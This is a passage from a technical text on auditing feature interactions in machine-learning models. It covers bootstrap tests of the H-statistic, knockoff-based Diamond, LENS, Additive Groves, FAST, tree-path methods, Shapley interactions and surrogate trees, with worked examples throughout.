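Friedman and Popescu addressed learned noise. They wanted to know how large H becomes when the true relation has no interactions but the model has to learn it from noisy data. Their method is a variant of the parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial datasets from a fitted model. For a numerical outcome it has five steps:

1. Fit an additive model $F_A$, which has main effects but no interactions, to the original training data. Friedman and Popescu use trees with a single split, which cannot combine features.
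2. Subtract the additive model's predictions from the actual outcomes to get the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the additive predictions. The artificial outcome for row $i$ is
$$\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \left(y_{p(i)} - F_A(x_{p(i)})\right),$$
where $p(i)$ is the row whose residual row $i$ receives.
4. Train the full model on the artificial data, with the same procedure and settings as the original, and compute H on it.
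5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The resulting values of H form the null distribution.

The artificial data keep the original inputs, with all their correlations, and roughly the original amount of noise. Because the data are generated from an additive relation, any interaction in the retrained models must come from noise or from the way the learner handles the inputs. If the original H is far above the retrained models' H values, noise is unlikely to explain it.

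For two classes, labelled −1 and 1, Friedman and Popescu draw each artificial label at random because there are no residuals to shuffle. The label is 1 with probability $(1+F_A(x_i))/2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the predictions for the four houses are also their actual sale prices, and the model exactly reproduces any prices in its training data. The additive predictions are 375, 225, 275 and 125, and the residuals are +25, −25, −25 and +25. There are six ways to assign two positive and two negative residuals to the four houses. One gives artificial prices of 400, 250, 250 and 100, in which size adds 150 in both locations, so unscaled H is 0.

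Four of the six arrangements give an unscaled H of 0, and the other two give 25, the same as the original value. Noise alone would therefore produce an interaction this large a third of the time, so we can't conclude from four sales that the market has one. The model certainly does have an interaction, though, because it appears in the model's predictions.

### What the bootstrap recovered

Friedman and Popescu tried the method on artificial data with 5,000 rows and 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome:

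$$F^*(x) = 9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7-x_8).$$

The features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a three-way interaction, $x_4$ and $x_5$ have a pairwise one, and $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ have only main effects. The added noise had half the standard deviation of the function. The full model was a weighted sum of 351 simple rules and linear terms. Allowing interactions cut the error in estimating the true function from 0.43 to 0.18, on a scale where always predicting the median scores 1.

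They ran the bootstrap ten times. For each statistic, they subtracted the average null value from the original value and compared the difference with the standard deviation of the null values. The one-against-all statistics showed strong interactions for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and somewhat weaker ones for $x_4$ and $x_5$. The pairwise statistics linked $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_3$, and linked $x_4$ and $x_5$ only to each other. A three-way version of H showed that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact jointly with $x_3$ and no other feature.

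This matches the formula, but the test was fairly easy. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that real relationships rarely divide so sharply into strong interactions and no interactions. They also plotted results for only the first ten features, which include just two of the 92 irrelevant ones. A search through all 4,950 pairs would have had many more chances to produce a false interaction.

In their example with real data, Friedman and Popescu used 13 features to predict median house values in 506 neighbourhoods around Boston. Allowing interactions reduced the prediction error from 0.37 to 0.33, a modest gain. The bootstrap gave strong evidence of interactions for air pollution, the number of rooms, distance to employment centres, the pupil–teacher ratio and the share of "lower status" residents. The number of rooms interacted with pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio. The share of lower-status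 residents interacted with pollution and with distance to employment centres. Friedman and Popescu found no three-way interactions involving either the number of rooms or the share of lower-status residents.

Predicted values rose sharply where both the distance to employment centres and the share of lower-status residents were very low. The model's most important rule also required low values of both and applied to only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill. Those five neighbourhoods may therefore account for much of the interaction.

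### The cost of retraining a network

Each bootstrap run requires retraining the full model. If a network takes six hours to train, ten runs take 60 hours and 100 runs take 25 days. The auditor also needs the original training data, the outcomes and the exact training procedure, which an outsider rarely has.

Ten runs give only a coarse p-value. If the original H exceeds all ten null values, the rank-based p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. With $B$ runs it can never fall below $1/(B+1)$. To avoid this limit, Friedman and Popescu used the mean and standard deviation of the null values, which describe the null distribution well only if it has a regular shape.

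Testing many pairs makes the problem much worse. If 1,225 pairs, the number among 50 features, have no interaction and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 61 will pass by chance. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does this even when the p-values depend on one another, as they do when they all come from the same models. To report $k$ of $m$ pairs at a rate of 5%, it requires $k$ p-values no larger than

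$$\frac{0.05\,k}{m\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m\right)}.$$

Gao and Sun calculate that reporting three interactions among 1,225 feature pairs would take about 63,000 bootstrap runs. Their boosted trees took seven seconds to train, so the test would take about five days. For a network that trains in an hour, it would take seven years. Ten features have only 45 pairs, but reporting three interactions would still take about 1,300 runs.

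Gao and Sun also tested the bootstrap with only 100 runs, applying it to H² for boosted trees in 440 experiments. When they computed p-values by rank, they found no significant pairs in any experiment. They then assumed that the null distribution was normal, which allows much smaller p-values. On data with 50 features and three true interactions, this version found all three but reported 74 pairs on average. On purely additive data, it reported interactions every time. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, whose H² varies widely from one fit to the next.

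### Knockoffs and Diamond

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond, a method that controls the false discovery rate without p-values or repeated retraining. Diamond adds fake features to the data and uses their apparent interactions to estimate how many of the other apparent interactions are false. Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in September 2025, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease leading biomarker interactions*.

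Each real feature gets a fake one, called a knockoff, that has the same relationships to the other features. For example, if age and income have a correlation of 0.6, the knockoff of age has the same correlation with income and with the knockoff of income. More precisely, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged. The method for generating knockoffs never uses the outcomes, so a knockoff carries no information about the outcome that the real features lack.

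Next, a model is trained on the real features and the knockoffs together, so 30 features become 60 inputs. For networks, Chen and colleagues add a first layer that pairs each feature with its own knockoff and gives both the same starting weight. After training, a useful feature should have a larger weight than its knockoff. The layer comes from DeepPINK, a 2018 method for selecting single features. Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) used it in *DeepROCK*, a forerunner of Diamond, and found that it greatly increased the share of true interactions detected.

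Diamond then scores the interaction between every pair of inputs, except pairs of a feature and its own knockoff. It does not use H. For networks, the usual score averages mixed second derivatives at many points between pairs of data rows. These derivatives are informative because the main test network uses a smoother activation function than ReLU.

The raw scores have a flaw. Two features that are each important tend to get a high interaction score even if they don't interact. Knockoffs are unimportant individually, so their pairs get low scores and make false interactions among real features look genuine. Diamond corrects for this in a step called non-additivity distillation. It models the raw score $e_{ij}$ as

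$$e_{ij} = s_{ij} + g_i(e_i) + g_j(e_j) + b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the importance scores of the two single features, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are fitted curves, $b_{ij}$ allows for bias tied to particular features and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A regression estimates the curves and the bias. Diamond subtracts them from the raw score and uses the remainder as its estimate of the interaction, $s_{ij}$. DeepROCK had used a simpler correction, dividing the raw score by the square root of the product of the two single-feature scores.

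Finally, Diamond chooses a cutoff. Above any given score there are $n_O$ pairs of real features and $n_K$ pairs that include at least one knockoff, of which $n_{KK}$ consist of two knockoffs. Diamond estimates the number of false pairs among the $n_O$ as $n_K - 2n_{KK}$ and picks the lowest cutoff at which

$$\frac{n_K-2n_{KK}}{n_O}\le q,$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. Suppose 20 real pairs lie above the cutoff, along with six that include a knockoff, one of which consists of two knockoffs. The estimated number of false pairs is 6 − 2 = 4, and 4/20 = 0.2, so the list just meets a target of 0.2.

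The subtraction corrects for double counting. When two irrelevant inputs form a false pair, each is equally likely to be real or a knockoff, so there are three pairs with a knockoff for every pair of real inputs. When a relevant feature forms a false pair with an irrelevant input, there is one pair with a knockoff for every pair of real inputs. In the example, the single pair of two knockoffs implies that about three of the six knockoff pairs join irrelevant inputs, which corresponds to one false pair of real inputs. The other three knockoff pairs involve a relevant feature, so they correspond to about three more false pairs of real inputs.

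### How well Diamond controls false discoveries

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on ten functions from an existing benchmark. Each dataset had 20,000 rows, half of them for training, and 30 features, of which ten affected the outcome. They repeated each experiment 20 times with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. Diamond kept the rate below this target for several kinds of network, boosted trees and other models. The rate stayed below the target even when they made faulty knockoffs by shuffling each feature separately, although Diamond then found fewer true interactions.

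The alternatives all exceeded the target false discovery rate. They included raw interaction scores without distillation, permutation p-values designed for neural networks (with either of two standard corrections for multiple tests), and a method based on the false discovery rates of single features. These methods found many true interactions but also too many false ones. Similarly, uncorrected scores in the DeepROCK experiments found nearly every true interaction but did not control the false discovery rate.

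Diamond's results on real data depended on the model. In a study of 442 diabetes patients, the top interaction was the same with three kinds of model, between body-mass index and blood triglycerides. With a transformer, another kind of neural network, Diamond found two different ones: blood pressure with high-density lipoproteins, and age with sex. Chen and colleagues found publications supporting all three, but this is weak evidence because medical research covers so many pairs of common measurements.

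The Diamond paper also lists several limits. The method is conservative, so it misses some true interactions, and it tests only pairs. It can also report an interaction between two features that do not interact directly but each interact with a third.

Gao and Sun ran Diamond's official code on the same ten functions and confirmed that the share of false pairs, 7% to 10%, stayed below the target. On additive data with 50 features, however, Diamond reported at least one interaction in 90% of runs with boosted trees and 65% with a network. Additive data contain no interactions, so every reported pair was false and the false discovery rate was far above 20%. In nearly all the false pairs from boosted trees, both features had main effects. The trees had attributed a little of these curved effects to the pair. The knockoffs had no effects that could be misattributed this way, so comparing the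 pairs with them didn't reveal the error. A short list from Diamond is therefore not proof that the data contain any interactions.

Diamond could not audit a deployed network even if it controlled the false discovery rate perfectly. It needs a knockoff for each input, so for a network with 30 inputs it has to train a new network with 60. The new network may have different interactions from the deployed one, as any second model trained on the same data might. Diamond is therefore more useful for studying the process that generated the data.

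### Comparing two networks

Gao and Sun propose a cheaper check on learned noise, called LENS. It trains two models with the same method on separate parts of the data and checks whether an interaction in one reappears in the other. For each pair of features, it subtracts the main effects from the joint partial dependence at a grid of points, which leaves remainders $r_1$ for the first model and $r_2$ for the second. It then computes

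$$\theta = \frac{\sum r_1 r_2}{\sum r_1^2},$$

with each grid point weighted by how common its values are. If the second model reproduces the interaction exactly, $\theta$ is 1. If the interaction in the first model is pure noise, $\theta$ is close to 0, because independent errors cancel on average.

LENS also requires the reproduced interaction to be large enough to matter, by default at least 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions. Without this minimum, two networks trained on additive data with 50 features agreed on an average of 403 interactions. Their median size was only 0.16% of the spread in predictions. The training method had produced the same small distortions in both networks, so these interactions were not random.

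The table gives Gao and Sun's results for data with 50 features. They designed LENS themselves, and their test data may suit it.

| Method | Model | Runs with a false report on additive data | False share of list, three true interactions | True interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² with 100 bootstrap runs, normal approximation | boosted trees | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Diamond, target 20% | boosted trees | 90% | 18% | 93% |
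| Diamond, target 20% | network | 65% | 14% | 93% |
| LENS | boosted trees | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| LENS | network | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An example with 678,013 French car insurance policies shows why an audit should still include interactions that a model has learned from noise. In the first of five random splits of the data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between a car's age and its region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Both models had learned regional adjustments for new cars from small numbers of policies, and these adjustments mostly did not match.

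LENS rightly rejects the regional interaction as a finding about French drivers. But the interaction typically changes the first model's predicted claim rate by about 6%, so an insurer using that model would overcharge some owners of new cars because of where they live.

LENS needs only a model's predictions, so an auditor could use a deployed network as the first model and train just the second, which would require the original training method and labelled data that the deployed network had not seen. The auditor could then list every interaction large enough to matter in the deployed network and mark those that the second network failed to reproduce. In a pricing or lending model, the marked interactions would be the first to question, because they affect people but lack good evidence.

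## Reading interactions from tree ensembles

The H-statistic needs only a model's predictions. In a tree ensemble, the auditor can also see which features each tree combines, and this rules out some interactions immediately and reduces the computation needed to find others.

### How a tree combines features

The tree below has two splits and predicts house prices in thousands.

```
            Good location?
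             /          \
           no            yes
           /              \
         150           Big house?
                        /      \
                      no        yes
                      /          \
                    200          400
```

A big house costs 200 more than a small one in a good location, but the same in a bad location. The difference of differences is (400 − 200) − (150 − 150) = 200, so location and size interact. If $g$ is 1 for a good location and $b$ is 1 for a big house, and both are otherwise 0, the tree computes $150 + 50g + 200gb$. The product $gb$ comes from the path that passes through both splits.

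A tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves. Each leaf contributes its value if the input meets every condition on the leaf's path, and 0 otherwise, so its contribution depends only on the features on that path. If two features never appear on the same path, each contribution depends on at most one of them, and the sum has no interaction between them. The same is true of a sum of trees, so two features can interact only if they share a path from root to leaf in at least one tree. For example, suppose a tree splits first on whether a house has a garden, then on location for houses with one and on size for houses without. Location and size cannot interact in that tree, though each can interact with whether the house has a garden.

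A similar rule for networks is much less useful. Tsang and colleagues prove that features can interact in a feedforward network only if they feed into a common hidden unit. But almost every weight in an ordinary network is nonzero, so almost every set of features meets this condition.

Two features can share a path without interacting. Suppose the ensemble adds a second tree that returns 200 for a big house in a bad location and 0 for any other house.

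| House | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good location, big | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| good location, small | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| bad location, big | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| bad location, small | 150 | 0 | 150 |

A big house now costs 200 more in both locations. The second tree computes $200b - 200gb$, and its $-200gb$ cancels the $+200gb$ in the first. Location and size share a path in both trees, but they do not interact in the ensemble. Friedman and Popescu warn of such cancellation and conclude that the analyst has to examine the whole model.

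### Turning trees into rules

Their own model, RuleFit, breaks trees into rules and reweights them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Grow several hundred small trees of varying size, each on a random part of the data and each correcting a little of the error left by the earlier ones.
2. Turn every node except the root into a rule that equals 1 if an input meets all the conditions on the way to that node, and 0 otherwise.
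3. Fit a weighted sum of the rules, plus a linear term for each numeric feature, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. This penalty, the lasso, typically sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero.
4. Compute H on the resulting model.

A tree with $t$ leaves gives $2(t-1)$ rules. The tree above has three leaves, so it gives four rules: "bad location", "good location", "good location and small" and "good location and big". A constant of 150, a weight of 50 on "good location" and a weight of 200 on "good location and big" reproduce the tree's predictions exactly, so the other two rules are unnecessary. With the linear terms, the model doesn't need many small steps to approximate a straight line.

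RuleFit's H has the same meaning and weaknesses as H on a network. Sorokina and colleagues demonstrated one weakness with the additive function $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, where both features ranged from −10 to 10. RuleFit estimated the interaction at 0.0243. After they removed all the points where both features were positive, the estimate rose to 0.0824, although the function still had no interaction. Computing partial dependence had required predictions in the empty quadrant, where no data constrained the model.

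### Forbidding an interaction

Additive Groves, a method from Sorokina and colleagues, avoids such queries because it measures only prediction errors on real rows. It trains one model without restrictions and another that is not allowed to combine the two features being tested. If the restricted model predicts clearly worse, the features interact.

It is hard to forbid the interaction without harming the model in other ways. Suppose location and size both matter but do not interact. A single tree that may not use both on the same path will probably split on location at the root, and then it can never use size. Its error rises even though there is no interaction. Averaging many such trees doesn't help, because most of them split first on the same feature. A sum of trees avoids the problem because one tree can model location while another models size.

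A Grove is a sum of trees. Training starts with very small trees and repeatedly replaces each one with a new tree fitted to the residuals of the others. The algorithm then increases the size of the trees in stages, retraining them the same way at each stage. The final model averages 100 Groves, each trained on its own random sample of the data. To forbid an interaction between location and size, the algorithm trains two candidates for every tree, one without location and one without size, and keeps the one with the lower error on rows outside the sample.

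With $F$ for the free model and $R$ for the restricted one, the score is

$$I = \frac{\text{RMSE}(R) - \text{RMSE}(F)}{\text{SD}(y)},$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error on test data and SD($y$) is the standard deviation of the outcomes. Sorokina and colleagues train the free model ten times with different random seeds and accept an interaction if $I$ exceeds three standard deviations of that model's scaled error.

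For the four original house prices (400, 250, 200 and 150), this score equals H if both models are as good as possible. The free model then has no error, and the restricted model is off by 25 for every house. The prices have a standard deviation of 93.5, so $I$ = 25/93.5 = 0.27, which is the square root of the H² of 0.07 found earlier. If individual sale prices vary randomly around these four values with a standard deviation of 50, the errors become 50 and 55.9, and $I$ falls to 0.06, while H on a perfect model of the average prices is still 0.27. Noise therefore makes an interaction harder to detect with Groves, even when its size in the underlying function hasn't changed.

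Sorokina and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 training rows generated from a known formula with ten features. After discarding two features that had little or no influence, they found six of the eight interacting pairs among the remaining features, missed two whose interactions were very weak, and reported no false ones. In records of house finches in the north-eastern United States, they found that year interacted with latitude and longitude. An eye disease had been spreading slowly through the region, so the effect of location on the number of birds changed over time.

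### Ranking pairs by what the main effects leave over

Groves need a new restricted model for every pair. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed a test called FAST that needs much less computation. FAST fits a model with main effects only, then looks for pairs of features that explain the residuals. For each pair, it cuts each feature's range once, dividing the data into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. It tries every combination of cuts, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and ranks the pairs by that error.

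The main effects leave residuals of +25, −25, −25 and +25 for the four houses. One cut between small and big and another between bad and good put each house in its own quadrant, so the squared error drops from 2,500 to 0. This reduction is also the numerator of H².

FAST is quick because it sorts each feature's values into bins and stores running totals of the residuals. It can then evaluate any combination of cuts without going back to the data. Lou and colleagues add the highest-ranked pairs to the additive model as two-dimensional terms, which people can read as heatmaps. Explainable boosting machines use this design.

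On Sorokina and colleagues' formula, this time with 10,000 rows, Groves ranked all 11 interacting pairs at the top but took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the additive model, and ranked ten of the 11 correctly. RuleFit's H, computed on 100 to 800 rows, was much less accurate than either. But FAST needs a lot of data when there are many pairs. With 100 features and 1,000 interactions, its average precision rose above 0.7 only with about a million rows.

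### Counting features on paths

Random forests grow deep trees whose paths contain many features. Iterative random forests look for groups of features that recur on these paths. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, designed the method for problems with two classes:

1. Train a random forest and measure the importance of each feature. Train another forest in which important features have a higher chance of being available at each split, and repeat this several times.
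2. Pick a random row from the class of interest and list the features on its path through a tree. Keep only those that also appear on the path of another random row from that class, and continue with further rows. Features that appear on a path by accident tend to drop out, while groups that often occur together survive.
3. Repeat the last reweighted forest and the search on new random samples of the data. A group's stability score is the share of samples in which the search finds it.

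The search does not list all possible groups of features, so the computation it needs does not rise steeply with the order of the interaction. In simulations, it recovered rules with up to eight features, while an ordinary random forest rarely recovered rules with more than two.

Basu and colleagues applied the method to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos to predict which ones act as enhancers (sequences that help switch genes on). Twenty pairs of DNA-binding proteins appeared in more than half of the samples, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of them. This is only indirect support, because two proteins can bind to each other without having a non-additive effect on the outcome. A plot of three proteins, Krüppel, Giant and Zelda, gives better evidence. When Krüppel binding was below its median, at most about 10% of sequences were active, whatever the levels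 of Giant and Zelda, but when it was above the median, the share reached 60% if Giant and Zelda were also strongly bound.

Such a check is necessary because features can share paths without interacting. Suppose a tree splits on location and then on size in both branches, with leaves of 150, 250, 200 and 300. Size adds 100 in either location, so there is no interaction, yet both features appear on all four paths. The tree at the start of this section does have an interaction, but the features share only two of its three paths. Before settling on FAST, Lou and colleagues looked for features that shared paths more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, but found that these counts did not correlate well with true interactions.

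Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, worked out when path counts can be trusted. They assume that the outcome is a sum of threshold rules, such as "$x_2$ and $x_3$ are both below 0.5", that the features are independent, and that no feature appears in two rules. They weight each shared path by its depth. With enough data, a group of features reaches the maximum possible score exactly when it consists of one or more complete rules. Two features with separate main effects therefore also reach the maximum as a group, so an analyst has to look for the smallest groups that do. Behr and colleagues also show that the share of features considered at each split must be neither so small that the paths hardly depend on the outcome nor so large that all the trees look alike.

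Researchers are still refining path counts. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) also records whether each feature has to be high or low. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) uses a feature group's frequency both on paths throughout the forest and on the paths that a single input follows. *Longitudinal Random Forests for Sparse and Irregular Response Trajectories* (2026) ranks groups of every size by how often their features share a path. Raw frequencies like these can rank two features highly just because each has a strong main effect, so they are better for suggesting interactions than for measuring them.

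### Shapley interactions, leaf by leaf

Shapley interactions measure how features combine in a single prediction. For the tree drawn above, suppose the input is a big house in a good location and the reference is a small house in a bad location. A feature is present if it has the input's value and absent if it has the reference's. With only two features, the interaction equals the local measure described earlier: 400 − 200 − 150 + 150 = 200.

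The same result comes from adding up the leaves. In the table, a 1 means that the house reaches the leaf.

| Leaf | Value | Both present | Location only | Size only | Neither | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad location | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 150 × (0 − 0 − 1 + 1) = 0 |
| good location, small | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 × (0 − 1 − 0 + 0) = −200 |
| good location, big | 400 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 × (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) = 400 |

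The contributions sum to 200. The first leaf contributes nothing because size is not on its path.

With $n$ features, the index averages this calculation over all subsets $T$ of the other features:

$$\phi_{jk}=\sum_{T}\frac{v(T\cup\{j,k\})-v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T\cup\{k\})+v(T)}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}},$$

where $v(T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ are present. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so direct calculation soon becomes impossible. Trees provide a shortcut. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derive a formula for each leaf's total contribution that depends only on how many features on its path must be present or absent. One pass through the trees then gives the exact interaction for a pair, and pairs that never share a path can be skipped because their interaction is zero.

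Other exact algorithms include TreeSHAP-IQ, from *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), and a faster successor from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026). Oh found that exact tree algorithms were 10 to 100 times faster than Oh's own method on tree ensembles, and recommends TreeSHAP-IQ for measuring interaction strength in these models.

An auditor should check how the software handles absent features. The interventional version above takes their values from reference rows. The more common path-dependent version follows both branches of a split on an absent feature and weights them by the number of training rows in each. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* notes that this version can give different explanations for equivalent trees. Suppose a model returns 1 for big houses in good locations and 0 for all others. Of the training houses, 40% are big in good locations, 10% are small in good locations, 30% are big in bad locations,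 and 20% are small in bad locations. For a big house in a good location, the path-dependent interaction is 0.10 if the tree splits on location first and 0.13 if it splits on size first. The interventional interaction, averaged over the training houses, is 0.20 for both trees.

### When the measures disagree

The next table compares four of the measures on functions that every model is assumed to fit perfectly. In $x_1x_2x_3$, each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The chessboard function divides the range of each of two features into four equal bands and returns 1 or −1 in alternating squares. The Shapley values are mean absolute values, computed with reference rows from the data.

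| Function and pair | Unscaled H | Groves score | Residual variance that FAST's cuts explain | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original house prices, size and location | 25 | 0.27 | 100% | 25 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$, pair (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Four-by-four chessboard | 1 | 1 | 11% | 1 |

For $x_1x_2x_3$, H and FAST miss the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ because it averages to zero over $x_3$. Groves give it the full score because a model that cannot combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot predict this function at all. The Shapley index is in between because it averages the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ without $x_3$, which is 0, and with $x_3$, which is 1 or −1. Only FAST fails on the chessboard, because its single cut per feature is too coarse for a pattern with four bands.

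The measures also describe different things. H and Shapley interactions describe a fitted model, so they include any noise it has learned. Groves and FAST test whether an interaction helps predict the labels. Path counts partly reflect how the trees grew, because trees with different paths can compute the same function.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Tree ensembles can provide evidence about the network if they are fitted to its outputs. Trees trained on the original labels only show which interactions the data support, and the network may rely on different ones even if it is equally accurate.

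In Lou and colleagues' experiments on ten real datasets, models with main effects and pairwise interactions reduced the error by an average of 16% on regression problems and 19% on classification problems, compared with purely additive models. Random forests, which can combine many features at once, reduced it by 17% and 21%. On average, the pairwise models were almost as accurate as the forests, although they had no interactions above order two.

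Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measured how much interactions can vary among accurate models. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose prediction loss is at most slightly higher than that of a reference model. The interaction score for a pair of features is the increase in loss from randomising both, minus the increases from randomising each alone.

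The study used a dataset from the debate over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. It contains records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and its six features form 15 pairs. The study multiplied a trained network's inputs by different factors and kept every version whose loss stayed within 0.05 of the original's. It compared the results with those from models found by perturbing the network's weights and by training from different random starting weights. The table shows the range of scores for three of the pairs.

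| Pair | Rescaled inputs | Disturbed weights | Different random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender and current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.00035 to 0.00021 | −0.00002 to 0.00002 |
| race and prior offences | −0.0015 to 0.0067 | −0.00029 to 0.00023 | −0.00001 to 0.00002 |
| age and race | −0.0009 to 0.0021 | −0.00026 to 0.00011 | −0.00001 to 0.00001 |

For each of the 15 pairs, the scores ranged from negative to positive with every method, so the sign of an interaction in one accurate model doesn't determine its sign in another.

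The size of the variation is harder to interpret because the study deliberately searched for extremes by rescaling the inputs. This produced ranges 77 to 480 times as wide as those from different random starts. The study shows that accurate models can differ much more than ordinary retraining would suggest, but not that they usually do. Even the most extreme score, −0.0136, is only about a quarter of the permitted increase in loss. However, every model in the main search was a modified version of one network, and trees trained on the labels could differ from that network in other ways.

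The score can also be nonzero when features don't interact. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with root-mean-square error, which does not add up across features. Suppose a perfect additive model has two independent features. Randomising one raises the error from 0 to 3, and randomising the other raises it from 0 to 4. Randomising both raises it to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the score is 5 − 7 = −2.

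In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on data from a known formula with 40 features. They describe the network as accurate, but the interactions read from it matched the true ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the network had failed to preserve the true interactions. The method for reading the interactions may also be partly responsible, since on this formula they report the same score for Tsang and colleagues' technique, which reads interactions from a network's weights.

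Three of the same researchers, Li, Barnard and Deng, have since developed a more general way to sample such models. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, they again warn that explaining a single model can mislead when others are nearly as accurate.

### Comparing the trees with the network

Trees trained on the labels still provide a useful second estimate of the interactions in the data. The auditor should apply the same measure to both models, on the same rows and the same output scale. Otherwise, differences between measures could look like differences between models. Unscaled H works for both models. To compare the shapes of the interactions as well, the auditor can compute $\theta$, the measure of agreement that Gao and Sun use in LENS, with the network as the first model and the trees as the second. If the network's remainders for the four houses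 are 25, −25, −25 and 25, and the trees' are 5, −5, −5 and 5, then $\theta$ is 0.2, which means the trees reproduce a fifth of the network's interaction.

If the network and the tree ensemble have an interaction of similar size and shape, it is less likely to be a quirk of how the network was trained, because a different learning method also found it. But if both models learned from the same rows, noise in those rows could have produced the interaction in both, so agreement with trees trained on fresh data is stronger evidence.

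An interaction found only in the network may be learned noise, or it may be a real pattern that the trees were too coarse to pick up. The auditor can remove the interaction by subtracting that pair's remainders from the network's predictions, then check the error on rows the network has not seen. If the error rises, the interaction was helping the network predict. If the error stays the same or falls, the network is treating some cases differently without any gain in accuracy.

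If only the trees have the interaction, the network may have missed something that the data support. FAST can test this because it works on the errors of any model. The auditor computes the network's errors on new rows, removes any main effects that remain in them, and runs FAST on the rest. Suppose debt is much riskier for borrowers with irregular incomes, but a credit network only adds the two effects. Its predictions will be too high in some quadrants of debt and income regularity and too low in others, and FAST will rank that pair near the top. Borrowers may pay the wrong price for their loans because the network leaves out this interaction.

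## Fitting trees to the network's own outputs

Trees trained on the original labels may not learn the same interactions as the network, so the auditor can train trees on the network's outputs instead. These trees are a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the network, and the auditor can look for the network's interactions in them.

### Replacing the labels

Suppose a big house in a good location sold for 380,000, but the network predicts 400,000. The training target for the surrogate trees is 400,000 rather than the sale price, because the audit concerns the network, and the surrogate should reproduce the network's errors.

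Unlike sale prices, which vary at random, the output of a network with dropout switched off is always the same for the same input, so a surrogate trained on it has no label noise to learn. The auditor can also create new training rows by sending new inputs to the network, so only the number of queries allowed limits the amount of data.

A surrogate can still fit badly, either because it had too few queries or because trees suit the function poorly. To find out, the auditor sends the network further queries that played no part in the fitting, and compares the answers with the surrogate's predictions. The usual score is

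$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum(\hat f-f)^2}{\sum(f-\bar f)^2},$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $\hat f$ is the surrogate's prediction, $\bar f$ is the average output, and the sums run over the test queries. This score is the surrogate's fidelity. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average.

An auditor can use one surrogate for a whole dataset. After fitting trees to, say, 50,000 of the network's outputs, the auditor can evaluate the trees instead of the network for the 13.75 million calls that the H-statistics for 10 features required. Partial dependence combines feature values from different rows, so the 50,000 queries should include such mixed rows as well as real ones. Otherwise, the trees have to extrapolate to many of the inputs used to compute H.

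ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP, two recent methods, build a surrogate for a single input, such as one movie review.

### Masking parts of one input

A movie review has no fixed columns like size and location, so *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a row of yes-or-no features that record whether each word is present. It masks a word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder. For example, masking the third and fourth words of "The sequel truly elevated the original" leaves only "The sequel" and "the original". The features can also represent sentences or image patches. Networks may not have been trained on texts full of placeholders, which can distort the results.

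The surrogate is trained to predict a single number. For a classifier, Butler and colleagues use the raw score of the class that the network chose for the full input. For a language model that writes an answer, they take its answer to the full input and measure how probable that answer is under the model after masking. The surrogate therefore doesn't predict what the model would write instead.

The simplest surrogate is a weighted sum with one weight per part of the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes one for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. The auditor deletes random sets of sentences, records the language model's response to each shortened prompt, and fits a lasso regression that gives each sentence a weight. A shortened prompt counts more in the regression if it is closer to the original.

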